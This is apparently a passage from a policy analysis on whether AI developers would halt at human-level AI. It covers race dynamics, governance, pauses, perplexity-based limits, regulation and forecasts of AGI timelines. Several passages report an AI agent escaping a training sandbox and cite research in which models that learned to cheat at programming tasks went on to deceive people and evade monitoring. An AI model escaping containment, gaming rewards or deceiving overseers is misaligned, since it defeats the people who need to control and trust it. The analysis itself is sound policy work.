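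The commitments therefore push companies to keep up with their competitors, whatever level of AI those competitors reach. If every developer stopped at human-level AI, Anthropic and OpenAI could plausibly still pay their bills. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

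OpenAI has less room to slow down than Anthropic. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover about two years of operating expenses without any revenue. OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it earns between 2026 and 2030, so it has to keep persuading investors that its best products are still to come.

### A model of the race

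*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) presents a simple model of how such competition affects safety. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.

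Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.3. To beat that, the other team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30% chance of success. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it has no reason to cut safety that far. The leader wins, with a 40% risk of disaster.

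With enmity of 1, the weaker team gains nothing from accepting defeat and would give up all its precautions to win. The leader can then keep a safety level of only 0.3 and still win, so the risk rises to 70%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 1, a lead of 0.1 would mean a 90% risk, and if the teams were equal, the winner would take no precautions.

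The result is different when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than losing. But it also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when:

s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these average risks of disaster:

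| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, more information usually increase the danger. The one exception for the number of teams is that adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. With enmity e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

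### How well the model fits the developers of 2026

Some of the model's assumptions match the current field. The leading developers are close together, which is the most dangerous position in the model when teams can see one another's progress. They can test each other's released AI systems but not unreleased ones, so their knowledge of one another's progress lies somewhere between the last two columns of the table.

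The assumption of a single winner fits AI development less well. Developers have overtaken one another repeatedly, and in December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the leading model. Being first has so far brought a few months of extra sales, which is hardly worth a large risk of disaster. Being first would matter more if AI research began to accelerate itself, because a lead of a few months might then keep growing.

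The teams are also not equally hostile to one another. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, and Google and Amazon own part of Anthropic, so they would profit from a competitor's success. The model also treats safety purely as a disadvantage, but developers now rely on their own AI models for research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that misaligned models could undermine its research and introduce vulnerabilities into its systems. A developer that neglected safety might therefore fall behind.

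Most importantly for whether projects will go further, no team in the model can drop out. If teams could withdraw, the result would depend on how many there were and how much they minded a rival winning. Two teams that know nothing about capabilities, with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, each choose a safety level of 0.5 and can expect a value of 0.375. One of them would do better to withdraw, with an expected value of 0.5, if the other then took full precautions because it had nobody left to beat. With five such teams, one that withdrew would gain almost nothing (0.125 instead of 0.12), because the other four would go on racing. At full enmity, a team would always lose by withdrawing. A developer in a crowded field therefore has little reason to stop alone, even if it doesn't much mind who wins.

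### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For almost seven years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI built AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter was too vague to determine when those rights would end. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to earn the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion.

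The clause gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would do so too early. OpenAI also had more to gain from going beyond AGI, because it would not have had to share the results.

The companies changed the terms twice, as OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026) announced.

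| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether OpenAI has AGI | An independent expert panel must confirm OpenAI's claim | No role in the announced terms |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel confirms AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a cap, whatever OpenAI builds |

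The October agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and the company set up its superintelligence team the following month. OpenAI, in return for its own new freedoms, agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, so Microsoft now profits from OpenAI's growth as a supplier as well as a shareholder.

Willison concludes from the April terms that the AGI clause no longer applies. The two companies now have no obvious contractual reason to argue over whether a system counts as AGI, but the terms also give them no reason to stop at AGI.

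### Who controls the decision

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders hold, through a joint company, a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

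Public shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders, however many shares they buy. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders lose this control only when fewer than three of them have remained in the joint company for 90 days. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the special share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The trust's power has no end date.

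The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes the founders' extra votes as a way to protect them from outside shareholder pressure. The votes protect the founders well against dismissal but not against a falling share price, which would make it harder to raise money and to reward staff with shares. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that the price might fall if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot and analysts decided that Anthropic was slow and too safe.

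This structure would let the founders stop at human-level AI, but it would also let them continue over shareholders' objections. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which appoints the board, can put the mission before profit, but that mission doesn't require OpenAI to stop at AGI. The foundation's shares would also be worth roughly $300 billion at the valuation OpenAI is seeking, so the foundation has a lot to lose if the company falls behind.

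### National rivalry

Governments may want a project to continue even when its owners would rather stop, for fear that another country will build superintelligence first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country that tried to win this race outright would put itself in danger. Its rivals would have good reason to stop it, because it could overpower them if it succeeded and would put everyone at risk if it lost control of the AI. They could steal its plans, disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

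Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They conclude that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke the conflict its supporters hope to win. They still want the United States to compete in AI, for example by making more of its own chips, and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Wang later joined Meta to lead its work on superintelligence.

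Critics, including some at the research organisation RAND, doubt that the analogy holds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a government might not notice that a rival was close to superintelligence, or might see a threat where there was none. Detection would be even harder if AI could improve its own software on existing chips, since there might be no new data centre for spies to find. Sabotage might also delay a project by only a few months, and it could start a war. These are strong reasons to doubt that the threat of sabotage would reliably hold countries back, but weaker reasons to think that a bid for sole control would be safe, because a frightened government might attack even if it was unlikely to succeed.

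A government can also penalise a company that sets its own limits. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August but that an appeals panel upheld the label in September. The dispute was about how the military could use AI, not how capable AI should become, but a developer that refused to build a more powerful system might expect similar treatment if officials thought the country needed one.

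### The commercial case for stopping short

Falling prices make it harder to recover the cost of a new model. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of one model by 20% and another by 80%. In *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, a Chinese commentary, 张 (2026) attributes the cuts partly to cheap open-weight competitors such as Kimi K3 and partly to business customers becoming more careful with their spending. After an 80% cut, a model needs five times as much use to earn the same revenue. Anthropic said that lower prices and discounts had reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before.

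If customers can soon get nearly the same abilities for much less, a developer might do better to stop paying for ever larger research programmes and make its existing models cheaper to run. Many customers could also value reliability more than superhuman ability. For example, an AI that gets each step of a 20-step task right 99% of the time will complete the whole task correctly only 82% of the time. An equally clever AI that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would succeed 98% of the time. The evidence that customers care about cost is stronger. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that some organisations have already cut back on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because of its running costs.

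Liability could also discourage developers from building systems that might do enormous harm. Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so the company might have to bear much of the loss itself. However, shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. If a company worth $1.4 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most 14% of the cost. Liability is therefore a better deterrent against moderate harm than against the disasters people most fear from superintelligence.

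Cheap competition affects leaders and followers differently. A company well behind the leaders can build on open-weight models and sell reliable tools without paying for frontier research. A leading company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments would find it much harder to survive on low prices, and the surest way to charge more is to have a model nobody else can match.

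## What could make a project stop or slow down

Despite these pressures, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their most advanced work in 2026. Each delay lasted only weeks, and both companies meant to continue afterwards. Stopping at human-level AI would take much more, probably a law or a binding agreement. Either would need someone with the authority to order a stop, a clear condition for ordering it, and a way for others to check that developers comply.

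### Pauses, delays and a shelved model

OpenAI has twice paused some of its training. According to Axios, it announced in August that it would stop some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company said that it then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Constantin reports that an AI agent had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for training, and quotes OpenAI as saying that it paused "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

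During the second pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) The delay did not follow an incident. Amodei calls it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

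The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland, who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continued, so when training starts in January, the company can use what it has learned since November to make up most of the lost time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of its researchers from capabilities to safety. This could matter more than the delay, since it slows the research itself.

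The companies made all these decisions themselves and could reverse them at any time. Outsiders can see when a company withholds a product but not whether it has stopped a training run. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with roughly the same access as employees and could check whether a run has stopped.

The companies acted because of a security failure, poor test results and a wish for higher standards. These reasons had nothing to do with human-level ability and could come up at any level of capability. Both companies have said they would stop altogether under some conditions. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. But each company would judge for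 itself whether its condition applied.

### Waiting periods between models

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model in research on AI capabilities. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency extend it. The rule would apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. He aims to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

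A waiting period slows this loop in a way that a single late training run does not, because the delay recurs with every new model. Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's median estimates for two milestones:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

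These figures are very uncertain. They also assume that the rule stays in force throughout, and the second row assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A real rule would probably have less effect, since a company could split a large advance into steps too small to count as significant.

Checking compliance would require access to a company's internal records. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed a rule that would be easier to check, which would bar a company from using a model in its own research until it had released the model to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears this would create perverse incentives. For example, a company in a hurry to use its new model might release it before it was safe.

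### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November is more ambitious, because it concerns how capable AI should become. Developers would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and would loosen them as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would also have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

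Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen if one didn't. In the same statement, OpenAI calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, concluded that OpenAI's two principles are a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

The proposal could still slow a project if the safeguards really are a condition. Monitoring could fail to keep up with capability, and a developer that took the proposal seriously would then have to wait, possibly for years. But Altman and Brockman clearly expect to pass the limits one after another. Their proposal would hold AI near human level only if safety research stalled at that point, and as it stands, each developer would decide for itself whether that had happened.

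Pachocki later put it more strongly in a December interview with MIT Technology Review, which Mowshowitz quotes: "We must establish a stopping point". His greatest worry is an arms race that produces systems people cannot control, and he thinks breakthroughs in pretraining could come within months.

### Perplexity as the measure

A limit on capability requires a way to measure it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word). If p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and N is the number of words, then:

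perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p)

Suppose a model gave the three words in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is each word's probability. Here it is about 1.39, so the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely words. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, which lowers the perplexity to about 2.5. A model that gave every word in the passage a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

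Pachocki sees most other training methods as ways to use the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict text. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, has also remained informative for years, while many other tests have become too easy. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

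Kaplan agrees that loss measures capability far better than total training compute does, but raises three objections to using loss as a limit.

Loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about the same loss as o3 but scored 22 points lower on Anthropic's capabilities index. 极客慢生活 (2026), in the Chinese column *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, puts the losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 at 0.902 to 0.904, and GPT-4.5's at 0.876. A rule against going below 0.89 would therefore have allowed o3 and blocked GPT-4.5, the less capable model.

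A developer can also easily make loss look worse without weakening the final model. For instance, the developer could make the model's predictions less confident, so that a word that should get a probability of 80% gets only 50%. Perplexity on that word would rise from 1.25 to 2, but the model would still rank the possible words in the same order, and the developer could undo the change later.

Finally, Kaplan objects that limiting only pretraining would lead developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A model that learns by earning rewards may find ways to get them without doing what its developers wanted. 极客慢生活 cites November 2025 research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat at programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

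Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much a limit on pretraining could slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models that started from equally good text predictors, capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). At that rate, two years of normal progress would take almost four. Ivanov considers this the largest slowdown such a limit could cause. Developers who could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into the other ways of improving models, so the real slowdown might be much smaller. Ivanov is also not sure the result applies to the leading closed models.

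Pachocki can answer some of these objections, because his "common limits" would combine perplexity with other measurements. He acknowledged other problems, including that the results depend on the choice of text and on how a model divides it into tokens. Developers would need to test their models on the same unpublished text before anyone could compare them.

Combining measures seems right, partly because they are useful at different times. A developer can use the loss at the end of pretraining to forecast how capable the finished model will be. A test of practical abilities is harder to game, but it gives no result until most of the training is over. Even together, these measures would only show that a developer had reached a limit, and someone would still have to make the developer stop.

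### Antitrust law

Agreeing on limits may also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, and argued that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument.

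In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

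A company that slows down on its own takes much less legal risk than one that agrees with its rivals to do so, which may be one reason Pachocki suggests that developers adopt the limits individually. But a developer acting alone has no assurance that its competitors will slow down too, and providing that assurance is the main purpose of an agreement. A law would solve both problems, because it would bind every company without requiring any of them to make a deal with its rivals.

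### Government oversight in the United States

The United States has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* describes it as voluntary but "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later.

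The White House issued an executive order with the accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

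Independent audits could make it harder for a company to hide poor safety practices, and Amodei notes that the accord also recommends steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, so it cannot force any company to stop, and it assumes that the companies will go on to build superintelligence.

The legislation Amodei wants would go much further. It would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to testing and admit embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It is the only American measure discussed here that could stop a project against its owners' wishes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas and that complying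 with the law should not protect a company from liability.

Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but expects constant disputes over its use, because nobody yet has a reliable science of AI risk. The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Officials would have to count chips and check how companies use them, which is difficult, but they would not have to decide whether a model was safe.

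### Whether one country can slow down alone

Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much time developers need to make AI safe. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. He says relatively little about other countries in his latest essay, but he considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. So if Lifland is right, the United States could not slow down for long enough without an agreement with China.

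Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume their work as slowly as they could without losing the race. Much depends on how China would respond to a pause, which nobody can confidently predict.

Neither government has shown much interest in such a deal. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) came out days after the accord. Amodei welcomes one American step, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help in an emergency, but it does not limit what either country builds.

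In November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Paris Call could help spread good practice, but it gives no developer a reason to stop at any particular level.

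### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence or AGI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple.

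Unlike the companies' pauses, this ban would apply only above human level, so developers could still build AGI. But the statement is short and does not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed, or how inspectors would recognise forbidden work. A ban that covered only individual models could also miss a company that ran many thousands of copies of a human-level system. Together, the copies might do what a superintelligence could, without any new training run for inspectors to find.

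Aguirre, who runs the institute, would stop earlier. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He wants developers to build "tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman at predicting protein shapes but does nothing else. He would also accept a good general assistant if it could not act on its own for long.

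This might preserve many of the benefits of AI, but it is hard to keep tools from becoming agents. A developer can turn an assistant into an agent by adding software that lets it plan, use a computer and check its own work. Customers want agents because they save more labour, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now sell them.

Aguirre therefore also proposes limits that inspectors could measure, including a cap of about 10^27 operations on training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was trained with just under that amount. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after two years a training run at the cap would achieve what takes 9 × 10^27 operations today, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability steady.

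*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes to address this problem with a far lower cap of 10^24 operations (about a thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute), monitoring of large groups of chips, and restrictions on research into better algorithms. These measures might stop projects from advancing, but governments would have to monitor research as well as hardware, and the leading AI companies would have to abandon their main business plans.

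### Earlier cases of restraint

Scientists have held back work they feared was dangerous before. Katja Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a case study for MIRI, describes the best-known example. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. Scientists around the world appear to have complied. In February 1975 a group of scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to each experiment's risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the experiments proved safer than feared.

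The Asilomar pause shows that researchers can agree to stop before anyone has been hurt. But it lasted only about seven months, and most of the work then resumed, so it is a better precedent for a delay than for a permanent limit. It was also an easier case than AI. Biologists could name the risky experiments in advance, whereas an AI developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. Many of the laboratories depended on public grants, which gave governments a simple way to enforce the rules, and few companies had yet invested in the technology.

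Grace's companion study, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), describes a case closer to the present rivalry. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade other scientists to keep their research on nuclear chain reactions secret, because he feared Germany would use it to build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and others then saw little point in holding back. Secrecy took hold in the United States only in 1940. This secrecy may have helped slow the German programme, which wrongly rejected graphite as a reactor material after American physicists had withheld their results on it.

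Szilard sought secrecy to slow a rival, and the United States went on to build the bomb itself. To the extent that secrecy worked, it was because few people understood the physics and the crucial results were still unpublished. AI developers have already published most of the basic methods, and anyone can download models that are only months behind the best.

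## When experts and forecasters expect general AI and superintelligence

How much time governments have to agree on limits depends on when AI will reach the levels they want to limit. Experts' and forecasters' middle estimates for when some form of general AI will arrive range from 2027 to 2116. Some of this spread is real disagreement, but much of it arises because the surveys asked about different things.

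### Early surveys

Before making GCRI's first list of AGI projects, Baum worked with Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel on one of the first surveys about when AGI would arrive. They questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for researchers working on general AI. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), the median participant gave AI a 10% chance of passing a Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. When participants imagined an extra $100 billion of funding, these dates changed by only a few years. Participants disagreed about whether AI would first pass a Turing test, pass exams for nine-year-olds or do research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

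Most of the 21 were active AI researchers, but people who attend a conference on general AI are probably unusually optimistic about it. A 2006 conference at Dartmouth College drew a broader group, including the surviving founders of the field. There, 123 people answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 41% chose "more than 50 years" while another 41% chose "never".

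For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. They wrote to about 550 people and received 170 responses. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

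Müller and Bostrom also mention that predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster around 25 years in the future, whenever people make them. The median in their own survey was about 27 years away. Surveys in 2023 and 2026, both described below, produced medians 24 years away. This could be a coincidence, but some experts may be choosing a date that feels neither imminent nor remote.

### Tasks and occupations

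Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has led the largest series of surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 results and compares them with those from 2016. All three surveys went to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or, in 2023, in a leading journal. The 2016 sample was 352 researchers, according to the Longterm Wiki.

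Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups had to consider what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
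|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the 2023 survey, the dates for machines being able to do every task and every occupation are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why, since occupations consist of tasks and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first considered four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the jobs hardest to automate may have made them more cautious.

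If respondents had not thought about the hardest jobs before estimating when AI could do every task, their 2047 date may be as misleading as their 2116 date. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the median respondent gave only a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. OpenAI aims to have a form of automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### The 2026 expert panel

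The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025. The institute regularly surveys the panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in scored tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

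The panel gave dates for AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
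- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that this happened by then, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047, and the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

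People often quote these dates without the condition. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The result is approximate, because combining medians does not reproduce any one expert's forecast.

### Metaculus, Hassabis and Legg

Metaculus is a forecasting website that anyone can join. In mid-2026 its median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, with the middle half of the forecast between March 2028 and October 2036. The system must pass a Turing test, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and show skill in robotics, according to the Longterm Wiki. On a separate question about "weakly general" AI, which has to pass easier tests with no robotics, the median was September 2027, with the middle half between September 2026 and November 2029.

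These medians move a good deal, so a single reading of Metaculus is a poor basis for a firm date. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 by October 2025, and 2030 again by mid-2026. The date for weakly general AI was June 2028 in June 2026, and about nine months earlier in the next available figures.

The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. This is a demanding standard, since few people could pass the general relativity test he has proposed.

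His co-founder Shane Legg uses a much lower threshold, "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. On 25 November, according to Digg, Legg put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

### The dates by milestone

The table is ordered roughly from the least to the most demanding milestone, though the order of neighbouring rows is debatable.

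| Milestone | Who and when | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a Turing test | AGI-09 participants, 2009 | 50% by 2040 |
| Passes an easier set of tests ("weakly general") | Metaculus, mid-2026 | Median September 2027 |
| Does the cognitive tasks that people typically can ("Minimal AGI") | Legg, November 2026 | Over 50% before 2028 |
| Does most professions as well as a typical person | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 50% by 2040 |
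| Passes harder tests, including robotics | Metaculus, mid-2026 | Median November 2030 |
| Has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Hassabis, October 2026 | Within two to three years |
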